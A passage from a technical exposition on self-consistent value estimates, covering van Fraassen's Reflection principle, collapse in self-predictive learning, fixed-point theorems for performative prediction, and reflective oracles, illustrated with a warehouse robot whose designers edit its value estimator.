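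An agent's current beliefs should match what it expects to believe later, according to Reflection, a principle the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. Given that your later credence in a claim will be x, your credence now should be x. If you don't know your later credence, your current one should equal its expected value. For a value estimator, this means that if Friday's estimate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, Thursday's should be 0.6.

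Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The philosopher David Christensen's best-known counterexample shows that following the principle can be an odd way to avoid that loss. Suppose you know you are about to take LSQ, an imaginary drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Today you would happily sell, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if you can fly. Under the drug, you would buy it back for 99 cents, which guarantees a loss of 98 cents. Following Reflection would prevent the loss, but it would require you to be 99% sure today that you can fly.

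Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types, of which LSQ is one. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget tonight's dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 10%, but you shouldn't doubt now that you are eating it. Van Fraassen (1995) replied that such examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his mind. He also offered a new argument that does not rely on betting.

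Briggs restricts the principle to cases where you are certain that your later evidence will be true and that you will respond to it by the standard rule of probability, adopting the credence you now have conditional on that evidence. LSQ violates one condition or the other. But Briggs accepts the principle's less comfortable implication in another case. A scientist at a small-town university believes in a groundbreaking result and knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs, justifiably, within three months. If the scientist expects that doubt to rest on sound evidence, they should already have some doubt now.

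Briggs gives a formula for mixed cases. If your later credence will be x, your present credence should be x − D, where D is how much you expect x to exceed what the evidence will support. In one example, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely if he reports heads. Given that report, heads is 95% likely, since he either knows (90%) or guesses correctly (5%). Your later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05 and your present credence, given that report, should be 0.95.

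The robot can do the same calculation. Suppose a rating of 0.5 after retraining has a 75% chance of reflecting sound delivery records and a 25% chance of reflecting a faulty clock that marked punctual parcels late. In the second case, the robot has no reason to change its estimate from 0.7. The right estimate on Thursday is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55, and D is −0.05. If retraining is as likely to overshoot as to undershoot by the same amount, D is 0 and the robot can follow Reflection even though it expects errors.

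Briggs points out that the formula follows from probability theory alone. The formula can subtract only the damage that the agent already foresees, so a robot that has never considered a faulty clock will go to 0.5. Ordinary temporal-difference learning subtracts nothing and treats each later estimate as an improvement, so if Friday's edit is damage, the following updates will spread it to the estimates for earlier situations.

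### Training a model and a value function to agree

Self-consistency can also be an explicit training goal. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained an agent's world model and value estimator to agree with each other on imagined experience. The two agree if the value estimate for each imagined situation equals the predicted reward plus γ times the estimate for the predicted next situation. Farquhar and colleagues adjusted both the model and the estimates, whereas Dyna, an older method, adjusts only the estimates to fit the model. They always combined this with ordinary training on real experience because they considered self-consistency insufficient on its own.

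A world model that predicts no reward anywhere is consistent with a value estimate of 0 everywhere, since 0 = 0 + γ × 0. The reward was fixed in the earlier examples, but here the model predicts it, so training can change it. Farquhar and colleagues compared three ways of closing the gap between the estimate and its target. The "residual" update adjusts both. The "direct" update holds the target fixed and adjusts the estimate, together with the part of the model that predicts the situation being estimated. The "reverse" update holds the estimate fixed and adjusts the target.

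In small random problems where each situation had its own stored value, the direct update learned values faster than Dyna, the residual update was ineffective and the reverse update was harmful. With deep neural networks, the residual update performed badly on five Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that it drifted toward trivial solutions like the one above. The direct update needed less experience than the baseline in all but one of these environments. It also produced a modest gain across 57 Atari games and improved play in Go on a small board.

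One reason may be that the direct update doesn't change the reward predictions, which are still trained on real rewards. But the method has a weakness that Dyna lacks. When Farquhar and colleagues initialized the reward model with random errors, the self-consistent agent's advantage shrank quickly, because the errors spread from the reward model into the predicted transitions and then back into the values. Some bad starting values could also reinforce themselves.

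The problem is worse without a reward. In self-predictive learning, one network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a second network predicts the next representation from the current one. If the first network gives every observation the same representation, the second can predict perfectly, but the representation is useless. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with value learning, where each target includes a real reward.

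Yet the method often works, which Tang and colleagues attribute to two features of the training. The predictor must adapt faster than the representation, and each update must treat the next representation as a fixed target. They prove that in an idealized version with a perfectly fitted predictor and infinitely small steps, the lengths of the representation's columns and the angles between them never change, so columns that start out different cannot become the same. In simulations on 100 random problems, columns that began at right angles stayed nearly perpendicular, but they started to line up when the researchers removed either feature.

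The useless solution is still a fixed point under this theorem, but training doesn't reach it from a varied start, which the random initial values provide. This is a weaker safeguard than a grounding signal, which would pull the estimator away from the useless solution wherever it started.

### Collapse in recent systems

*TD-JEPA* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for self-prediction in a harder case, where the target includes the network's own prediction for the next step, as in temporal-difference learning. The proof also assumes an optimal predictor at every step. *R2R2* (2026) adapts self-prediction to agents that reuse their experience heavily. It builds on the finding that, under idealized conditions, self-prediction captures the main patterns in how situations follow one another.

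Many recent designs also add a regularizer, a training penalty that forces representations to vary. Experiments without it show that prediction error can be low even when a model works poorly. In *SJEPA* (2026), removing the penalty made prediction error about 1,400 times lower than in the intact system, but the representations nearly stopped varying. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) also measured the effect on planning. Without the regularizer, a world model's prediction error fell to about two millionths, while the agent's success rates on four tasks dropped from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these rates are rough because they come from a single run of 50 attempts, but success fell on every task.

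Avoiding collapse is only a first step. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a representation can keep all the information about a situation and still mix together its separate causes.

A related failure occurs when a model's own answers replace a reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies reinforcement learning without labels, in which a model reinforces the answers it already tends to give. Networks trained this way often collapsed, and more often when they learned many tasks together, because a change that reinforced one answer also pushed the others in the same direction. A network built without such a shared direction never collapsed. Adding a bonus to the training prevented collapse in the ordinary network but did not restore accuracy. Like the regularizers, the bonus ruled out one bad fixed point without supplying evidence about which answers were right.

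### When the estimator defers to the world model

A value estimator might also learn to take its estimates from the world model. One proposal about brain-like agents starts from the premise that the estimator is a fairly simple function shaped by past rewards, so it handles long and unfamiliar plans poorly. For instance, it won't rate saving 1,000 lives anywhere near 1,000 times as highly as saving one.

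The world model generalizes better than the value estimator. Once it includes the agent, it can estimate what the agent's goals are and how well a plan would serve them. If these estimates predict later rewards better than the value estimator's own do, ordinary learning will give them more and more weight. Eventually the value estimator may do little more than repeat them, and the agent will then pursue whatever goals its world model attributes to it.

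Byrnes objects that learning doesn't stop at that point. If the estimator predicts a reward and none arrives, the next update lowers the prediction, whatever produced it. A concept such as "my utility" also becomes motivating only through its association with rewards, so people who define their utility as the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons will not start to care about buttons.

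In terms of the earlier model, Byrnes argues that q stays above 0. Let m be the world model's forecast of the estimator's output, and let the estimator compute v = (1 − q)m + qr. If the world model is accurate about the estimator, then m = v, and the equation again reduces to q(v − r) = 0. Both parts therefore settle on r if there is any outside evidence (q > 0), but can settle on any number if there is none. A better world model doesn't help in the second case, because it will correctly predict whichever number the estimator outputs.

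Byrnes's objection is strongest for plans that produce results quickly. A person who picks the lock of a cabinet to get candy finds out within minutes whether the plan was worth it. For a plan whose results are decades away, q could stay close to 0 for most of that time, and the world model's beliefs about what the agent wants would go almost unchecked.

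## When a self-consistent estimate exists

If an estimate affects only its own training signal, the route still has a value for the estimate to match, but if it also affects the outcome, there may be no estimate that comes true. For example, the dispatcher made every rating wrong by blocking the loading bay whenever the robot rated it at 0.5 or more. Economists argued about whether all public forecasts have this problem, and the theorems they used also apply to value estimators.

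### The dispute over public forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that an authoritative forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. He thought this problem affected all predictions about the social world but not predictions about nature.

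In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon replied with a study of election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. Publishing a correct private prediction may well make it false, but the forecaster can instead publish a different number that will be correct after people react to it.

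For example, suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast P attracts voters to the leader, so the result is 0.55 + 0.2(P − 0.5). A forecast of 55% leads to a result of 56%, but a forecast of 56.25% leads to a result of 56.25%. If voters favor the underdog instead, and the result is 0.55 − 0.2(P − 0.5), the correct public forecast is about 54.2%.

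This works for any continuous reaction map g (one whose graph has no jumps) that takes estimates between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 1. Let h(v) = g(v) − v, the amount by which the estimate v turns out too low.

- At v = 0, h(0) = g(0), which is at least 0.
- At v = 1, h(1) = g(1) − 1, which is at most 0.
- Since g is continuous, so is h. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through 0. So h(v) = 0 for some v, and therefore g(v) = v.

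Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also give a version with a pencil, which they credit to Simon. You can't connect a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the right edge without touching the diagonal, unless you lift the pencil or leave the square.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events lie in private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds an exception in cases such as bank runs, where people do whatever they expect others to do. If everyone believes the public forecast, it can come true even though no correct private forecast is possible, so the forecaster's main problem is credibility.

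### Brouwer's theorem

A value estimator usually rates many plans, and its rating of one can affect the value of another. A high rating for the front gate, for instance, may draw robots away from the loading bay and make the bay faster. The estimate v is then a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and so is g(v). The intermediate value theorem no longer suffices, so Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In the form given in *Economic Networks* (2022), it states that if C is a convex compact set in n-dimensional space and g is a continuous function from C to itself, then g has at least one fixed point in C. (C must also contain at least one point.)

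"Compact" means here that C is bounded and includes its edges. If C is the whole real line, which is unbounded, g(v) = v + 1 has no fixed point because every estimate leads to a value 1 higher. If C is the range from 0 up to but not including 1, which lacks its upper edge, g(v) = (v + 1)/2 has no fixed point because the only solution to g(v) = v is 1. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of C stays inside C. A ring isn't convex, and rotating it by a quarter turn has no fixed point because every point on it moves.

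Value estimates meet both conditions. If utility is between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.9, every discounted total is between 0 and 10, so the possible lists of n estimates form an n-dimensional box. The remaining condition is continuity, which most of the objections concern.

### Can reactions be continuous?

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, such as Henshel (1995), think the 1954 result rarely applies because people's reactions to forecasts are seldom continuous. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices.

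Barrow's objection is correct for a single choice, but the probability of a choice can vary continuously. The warehouse robot either reserves the bay or doesn't, yet g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v was continuous because the estimate changed how often the robot reserved it. Similarly, 1,000 voters can produce only 1,001 vote shares, but the expected share can change smoothly with the forecast if each voter's reaction is uncertain.

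Hard cutoffs are a more serious problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success is below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student's prospects. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a model of an exchange economy under uncertainty may also have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

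### An edit with a cutoff

Designers who edit a value estimator can easily create such a cutoff. Suppose they check the warehouse robot's rating of the loading bay route every evening. If it is above 0.5, they worry about overconfidence and edit the estimator to favor slow, careful driving, after which 20% of parcels arrive on time. Otherwise, they edit it to favor speed, and 80% arrive on time. The utility function stays the same throughout, so the reaction map is

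g(v) = 0.8 if v ≤ 0.5, and g(v) = 0.2 if v > 0.5

An estimate of 0.8 leads to a value of 0.2, and an estimate of 0.2 leads to a value of 0.8. No single number is self-consistent. The closest is 0.5, which is too low by 0.3. Lower estimates are too low by more than that, and higher ones are too high by more than 0.3. Since no correct estimate exists, a better world model wouldn't help the robot find one.

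The direction of the jump matters. If high estimates led to 0.8 and low ones to 0.2, both 0.2 and 0.8 would be fixed points. In general, a reaction map that never decreases has a fixed point however large its jumps are, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

### Kakutani's theorem

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to correspondences, which assign a set of values to each input. A fixed point of a correspondence G is an estimate v that belongs to G(v), the set of values that can follow when the agent reports v.

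*von Neumann's Minimax Theorem for Continuous Quantum Games* (2020) gives a convenient form of the theorem. A correspondence G from C to subsets of C has a fixed point if it meets three conditions. The edit example shows why the second and third are necessary.

- **The domain C is nonempty, compact and convex.** This is the same condition as in Brouwer's theorem.
- **Every set G(v) is nonempty, compact and convex.** For a single number, this means that G(v) is an interval that includes its endpoints, or just one point. If the designers had no response to an estimate of 0.5, G(0.5) would be empty. If G(0.5) contained only 0.2 and 0.8, it would have a gap in the middle, and 0.5 would still not be a fixed point.
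- **The graph of G is closed.** If a sequence of estimates approaches v, and values that can follow from them approach y, then y must be in G(v). The original edit rule violates this condition. Estimates of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on all lead to 0.2, but an estimate of exactly 0.5 leads only to 0.8.

We can meet all three conditions by filling the jump, letting G(0.5) be the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The only value is still 0.8 below 0.5 and 0.2 above it. The graph now has a vertical segment at 0.5 that crosses the diagonal. Since 0.5 is between 0.2 and 0.8, it is a fixed point, and it is the only one.

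The general proof can use approximations. Replacing the vertical segment with a steep sloping line gives the graph of an ordinary continuous function, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Making the line steeper and steeper produces a sequence of these fixed points. Because C is compact, some subsequence converges to a point of C, and the conditions on G ensure that this limit is a fixed point of G.

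A later extension to infinitely many dimensions makes it possible to apply the same idea to computer programs that reason about each other.

### Randomizing between the two edits

Physically, filling the jump means that the designers randomize when the estimate is exactly 0.5. If they choose the speed edit with probability p and the careful edit otherwise, the expected value is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

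Each number from 0.2 to 0.8 corresponds to one probability p, and p = 0.5 makes the estimate of 0.5 correct. If the cutoff were 0.7, the designers would need p = 5/6.

The fixed point given by Kakutani's theorem belongs to the filled correspondence, and the theorem does not imply that the designers will randomize. If they always choose the speed edit at 0.5, as their original rule requires, the value is 0.8 and the estimate is wrong. The fixed point is therefore useful only if the designers change their rule or something else makes their response random.

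Game theorists fill gaps in the same way. A player who is indifferent between two actions can choose either one or any random mixture of them, so the player's set of best responses is convex. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) uses Kakutani's theorem to prove John Nash's result that every two-player game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if players can randomize. The player has no reason to avoid or prefer the mixture that the equilibrium requires.

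The randomness can sometimes come from noise. Suppose the designers' cutoff varies each evening, uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55. As the estimate rises through this range, the probability of the careful edit rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The average value falls continuously from 0.8 to 0.2 and equals the estimate at 0.5. Because the average value changes continuously with the estimate, Brouwer's theorem is enough to show that a self-consistent estimate exists.

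The estimator can randomize instead of the designers. If it reports 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half, the designers make each edit half the time. The average value is then 0.5 and the average estimate is 0.505. Perdomo uses a mixture of this kind to show that forecasts can be right on average even where no single forecast is right. But each report is still wrong by at least 0.3, and anyone who can distinguish 0.5 from 0.51 knows whether it is too high or too low.

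### Existence of stable models

Designers usually retrain a whole model instead of adjusting one number. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studied the existence of fixed points in this setting. Training chooses a model's parameters θ from a set Θ. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. A loss function measures how badly a model fits a data point.

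A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model in Θ has a lower average loss. Retraining on that data would give no reason to change the model. In the simplest case, the model is a single estimate v, the data record whether each parcel arrived on time (1) or late (0), and the loss is the squared error. The best fit to the data is then their average, g(v), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g.

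Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists under three assumptions.

- The set Θ is compact and convex.
- The distribution map is sensitive with some finite constant L, which means that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most L times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions as the least average distance one must move probability to turn one into the other.
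- The loss is continuous in the data and parameters together, and convex in the parameters. Convexity means that a model halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses, and similarly for other mixtures.

For the proof, let G(θ) be the set of all models in Θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ). A stable model is then a fixed point of G, so it is enough to check Kakutani's conditions. G(θ) is nonempty and compact because the points where a continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum form a nonempty compact set. G(θ) is convex because any mixture of two models with the lowest loss has a loss no higher. The graph of G is closed because the data change continuously with θ, so a limit of best fits is a best fit to the limiting data. This step uses Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the solutions of an optimization problem change with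 its inputs.

The proof uses Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's because several estimates can tie for the best fit. If half the parcels are on time and the loss is the absolute error, every estimate from 0 to 1 has an average loss of 0.5, so all of them are best fits.

Any finite L is enough for a stable point to exist, but the edit rule with a cutoff has no finite L. Moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.5001 changes the on-time rate by 0.6, and an arbitrarily small move past 0.5 causes the same jump. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks because their best fits can be separate points with worse models in between. A neural value estimator may still have a stable point, but this theorem doesn't guarantee one.

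### What existence proofs leave open

People can know that a self-consistent estimate exists without knowing how to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. The correct forecast depends on that level of trust, so the forecaster may never learn it. To calculate its fixed point, a robot would similarly have to know how its designers respond to every rating. Even with complete knowledge, the calculation can take a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

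Perdomo gives a method that doesn't require knowing the reaction function or assuming it is continuous. The forecaster makes a series of forecasts, observes each outcome, and chooses each new forecast so that past errors on similar forecasts roughly cancel. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n forecasting rules at random for each prediction. Its average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even when weighted by any test from a chosen list, such as whether the forecast was high. In the edit example, forecasts far from 0.5 would always be wrong in the same direction, so the forecasts must gather around 0.5 to pass tests that compare nearby forecasts. But the method needs many rounds with the designers reacting the same way throughout, and the final predictor is right only on average.

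Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems also allow more than one fixed point, as in the bank run example. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this the main difficulty with self-consistent forecasts, because self-consistency gives the forecaster no reason to choose one fixed point over another.

A self-consistent forecast can also be a bad one, even when judged only on accuracy. In Perdomo's example of a jump, the probability of an event is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a slightly higher number gives forecasts that are right on average. But the event then happens about half the time, so the average squared error is about 0.25, as high as for any fixed forecast. Always forecasting 0 would be slightly too low, since the event would have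 a probability of 0.01, but the average squared error would be only 0.01.

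## Reflective oracles

Suppose a robot had the complete program for its warehouse, including its own code and its designers' editing rule. If it ran that program to find the value of a route, the calculation would never finish, because the program contains the robot's value estimator, which would run the program again. A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and it sometimes answers at random.

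### Why a program can't predict every program that consults it

Suppose a program P could take the code of any other program and correctly report whether it outputs 0 or 1. Anyone could then write a liar program, L, that runs P on L's own code and outputs the opposite of what P reports. (A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain its own code.) P would be wrong about L, so no such P exists. The dispatcher who blocked the loading bay whenever the robot rated it highly made the robot's rating wrong in the same way.

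Even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that agents can predict each other consistently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that never use chance, and each can read the other's code and predict its choice. For any pair of choices, the losing player would have predicted the loss and chosen differently, so no pair is consistent.

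A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether an ordinary program will ever finish. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other programs that have one.

### The two conditions

Fallenstein and colleagues get around the problem by asking about probabilities. A query to their oracle is a pair (M, p). M is a program that may flip coins and consult the oracle, and that is certain to finish and output 0 or 1. The number p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and a reflective oracle meets two conditions:

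- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, with any odds. Each call is a separate random draw, even if a program repeats the same query. A table of the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

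The liar program L can now query the oracle instead of P. It makes the query (L, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than 0.5, L outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so x = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If x is greater than 0.5, L outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so x = 0, which is also a contradiction.
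- If x = 0.5, L outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle is therefore equally likely to answer 0 or 1 to this query. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that L would output 1 with probability 0.7.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

One liar program is easy to satisfy, but an oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, and changing its answer about one program can change what many others do. The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* treats the whole table of answers as a single point and looks for a fixed point. It uses two functions:

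- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p).
- eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1.

Both functions take values between 0 and 1. Here a "program" includes the current state of its memory, so a program that has run for one step counts as another program. This lets us check eval one step at a time.

The proof then defines a correspondence f, which assigns to each pair (query, eval) a set of revised pairs (query′, eval′). The revised oracle answers have to fit the old probabilities. If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1. If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0. If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1. The revised probabilities have to fit whatever M does in its next step:

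- If M stops and outputs 1, eval′(M) = 1. If it stops and outputs 0, eval′(M) = 0.
- If M makes an ordinary step and becomes N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, eval′(M) = r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′).
- If M makes an oracle query that gets the answer 1 with probability q, eval′(M) is the same kind of average, with q taken from the old query table.

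For the liar program, the last rule gives eval′(L) = 1 − q, where q = query(L, 0.5). At a fixed point the revised pair equals the old one, so eval(L) = 1 − q. Only q = 0.5 also satisfies the rule for oracle answers.

Kakutani's theorem supplied the fixed point for a single estimate. Here there is one coordinate for every program and every query, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952. The pairs (query, eval) form a box with infinitely many sides of length 1. The box is convex, and it is compact if two points count as close when they are close in each coordinate separately. Each set f(query, eval) is nonempty, closed and convex because, for each coordinate, it either fixes the value at one number or allows any value between 0 and 1.

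The graph of f also has to be closed. This means that if a sequence of pairs converges and the revised pairs converge too, the limit of the revised pairs must be an allowed revision of the limit of the original pairs. The rules for eval′ are equations between continuous quantities, so they still hold in the limit. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some point in the sequence onward, so the revised oracle answer is 1 from that point on and its limit is also 1. The case eval(M) < p works the same way, and if eval(M) = p there is nothing to check. All the conditions of Fan's theorem hold, so f has a fixed point.

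We still have to show that eval gives true probabilities at the fixed point. Induction on the number of steps T shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most the probability that M does not output 0 within T steps. If M is certain to finish, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows, so eval(M) equals that probability. The two rules for oracle answers then become the two conditions for a reflective oracle.

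A program that might run forever leaves a gap between the bounds. If a program loops in a single state, the rule for ordinary steps reduces to eval(M) = eval(M), which any number satisfies, just as any prediction was self-fulfilling for the worm in uniform sand. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to such programs by changing the second condition so that the oracle must answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

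### Turning a value into a probability

The oracle answers questions about probabilities, so a question about value has to be restated as a question about a probability. The total discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1.

A program V can then output 1 with exactly this probability. V simulates the world one step at a time, with the estimator, the planner, the training runs and the designers all inside the simulation. After each step, V stops with probability 1 − γ. When it stops, it outputs 1 with probability equal to the utility of that step, and 0 otherwise. It stops at step k, counting from 0, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the utilities are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, V outputs 1 with probability

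(1 − γ)(u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …)

averaged over everything else that happens by chance. This is the scaled value. With γ = 0.9 and a utility of 0.5 at every step, the total value is 5 and V outputs 1 half the time.

The agent finds the number by binary search. It first makes the query (V, 0.5), then tries 0.75 if the answer is 1 or 0.25 if the answer is 0. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries narrow the number down to an interval of width 1/1,024. The simulated estimator inside V does the same, making queries about V instead of running V again, so there is no regress.

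Whoever writes V still has to choose which utility function scores the later steps. If V calculates the hedonistic value, the oracle will correctly report that switching to "always 1" is worth 1.

The oracle supplies the fixed point that was missing for the edit with a cutoff, which left 20% of parcels on time if the estimate was above 0.5 and 80% otherwise. A program V simulates one delivery and makes the query (V, 0.5) to find out which edit the designers will choose. If the answer is 1 with probability x, then V outputs 1 with probability 0.2x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. As with the liar program, this probability must equal 0.5, so x = 0.5 and the value is 0.5.

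The designers could produce the same fixed point by randomizing, but here the oracle supplies the randomness, so they can keep their rule. The robot computes its estimate with a finite number of queries. The estimate will be slightly above 0.5 half the time and slightly below it otherwise, and the designers choose the edit accordingly. The value of 0.5 is therefore correct only before the robot queries the oracle, and the forecast is right only on average, as with an estimator that randomizes.

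### An agent that maximizes utility with one query

To choose between two actions, 0 and 1, an agent doesn't need to find either value. Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that makes a single query. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world if the agent's action is a, and let u be a utility function with values from 0 to 1. A comparison program E simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability

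(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

The difference between the utilities is between −1 and 1, so this number is always between 0 and 1. The agent makes the query (E, 0.5) and takes the answer as its action.

Actions 1 and 0 have expected utilities U₁ and U₀. E outputs 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, which is greater than 0.5 exactly when U₁ > U₀. If U₁ > U₀, the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes action 1. If U₁ < U₀, the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes action 0. If U₁ = U₀, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are equally good. This proves one direction of their Theorem 3.1. The other direction follows by reversing the steps. If the agent always picks an action with the highest expected utility, the oracle meets its two conditions for the query (E, 0.5).

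For instance, action 0 might earn $20 and action 1 might earn $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the winner with the next one, and so on.

The agent couldn't get the same result by averaging many simulations, because the simulated world may contain other agents that simulate this one in return. Estimating each value to a fixed precision wouldn't always work either, because it can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference.

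W(a) replaces the agent's action and leaves everything else in the world as it was. This is the approach of causal decision theory, which judges an action by the consequences it causes. If the world contains a second copy of the agent, W(a) does not change what the copy does.

### The answers are not unique

The liar program has only one consistent answer, but a program T that makes the query (T, 0.5) and outputs the oracle's answer has several. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, T also outputs 1 with probability x.

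- x = 1 is consistent, because T always outputs 1 and the oracle must answer 1.
- x = 0 is consistent, because T always outputs 0 and the oracle must answer 0.
- x = 0.5 is consistent, because T's probability is exactly at the threshold and the oracle may answer at random.

Any other x fails. If x were 0.8, for example, T would output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

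Suppose the robot reserves the loading bay if and only if the oracle reports that the chance of an on-time delivery is above 0.5, and the parcel arrives on time if and only if the bay is reserved. The program T simulates this delivery. Three different reflective oracles all report the robot's chance of success correctly, but the robot always succeeds with the first, always fails with the second, and succeeds half the time with the third.

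The same thing happens between agents. Suppose two robots each choose the loading bay (action 1) or the front gate (action 0), and each gets a utility of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If the second robot goes to the bay with probability s, the first robot's comparison program outputs 1 with probability (s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s. The first robot therefore goes to the bay if s is above 0.5 and to the gate if it is below, and the second robot responds to the first in the same way. They can both always go to the bay, both always go to the gate, or both choose at random with equal odds, in which case they meet only half the time.

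These are the game's three Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Theorem 4.1 in *Reflective Oracles* proves the general result that if each agent chooses by a query about its own comparison program, the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on those queries. A stronger form of the existence theorem shows that we can fix the oracle's answers on some queries and then find suitable answers for the rest. So every Nash equilibrium of the game, including the one in which the robots keep missing each other, comes from some reflective oracle.

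Each robot maximizes its expected utility under all of these oracles. A robot that would prefer a different equilibrium cannot select a different oracle through its actions.

### Can anyone compute the answers?

In simple cases, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can also find suitable oracle answers. Fallenstein and colleagues show this by using the connection with game theory in the other direction. Suppose there are n queries whose programs consult the oracle only about queries on the same list, and each program makes at most B calls. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For each query (M, p), one main player gets a payoff of p for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player gets an average payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. This player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and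 0 if it is below. Other players act as independent copies of the main players and stand in for separate oracle calls. The edit with a cutoff needs one query and one call, so three players are enough.

No program can calculate the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 for every query, even to within 1/3. Suppose one could. A new liar program could use it to estimate this probability for the query about itself at 0.5, then output 0 if the estimate was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. This liar never flips a coin or calls the oracle, so it always gives the same output, and the oracle must always answer with that output. The true probability is therefore 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to tell which. The liar then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the requirement that the two match.

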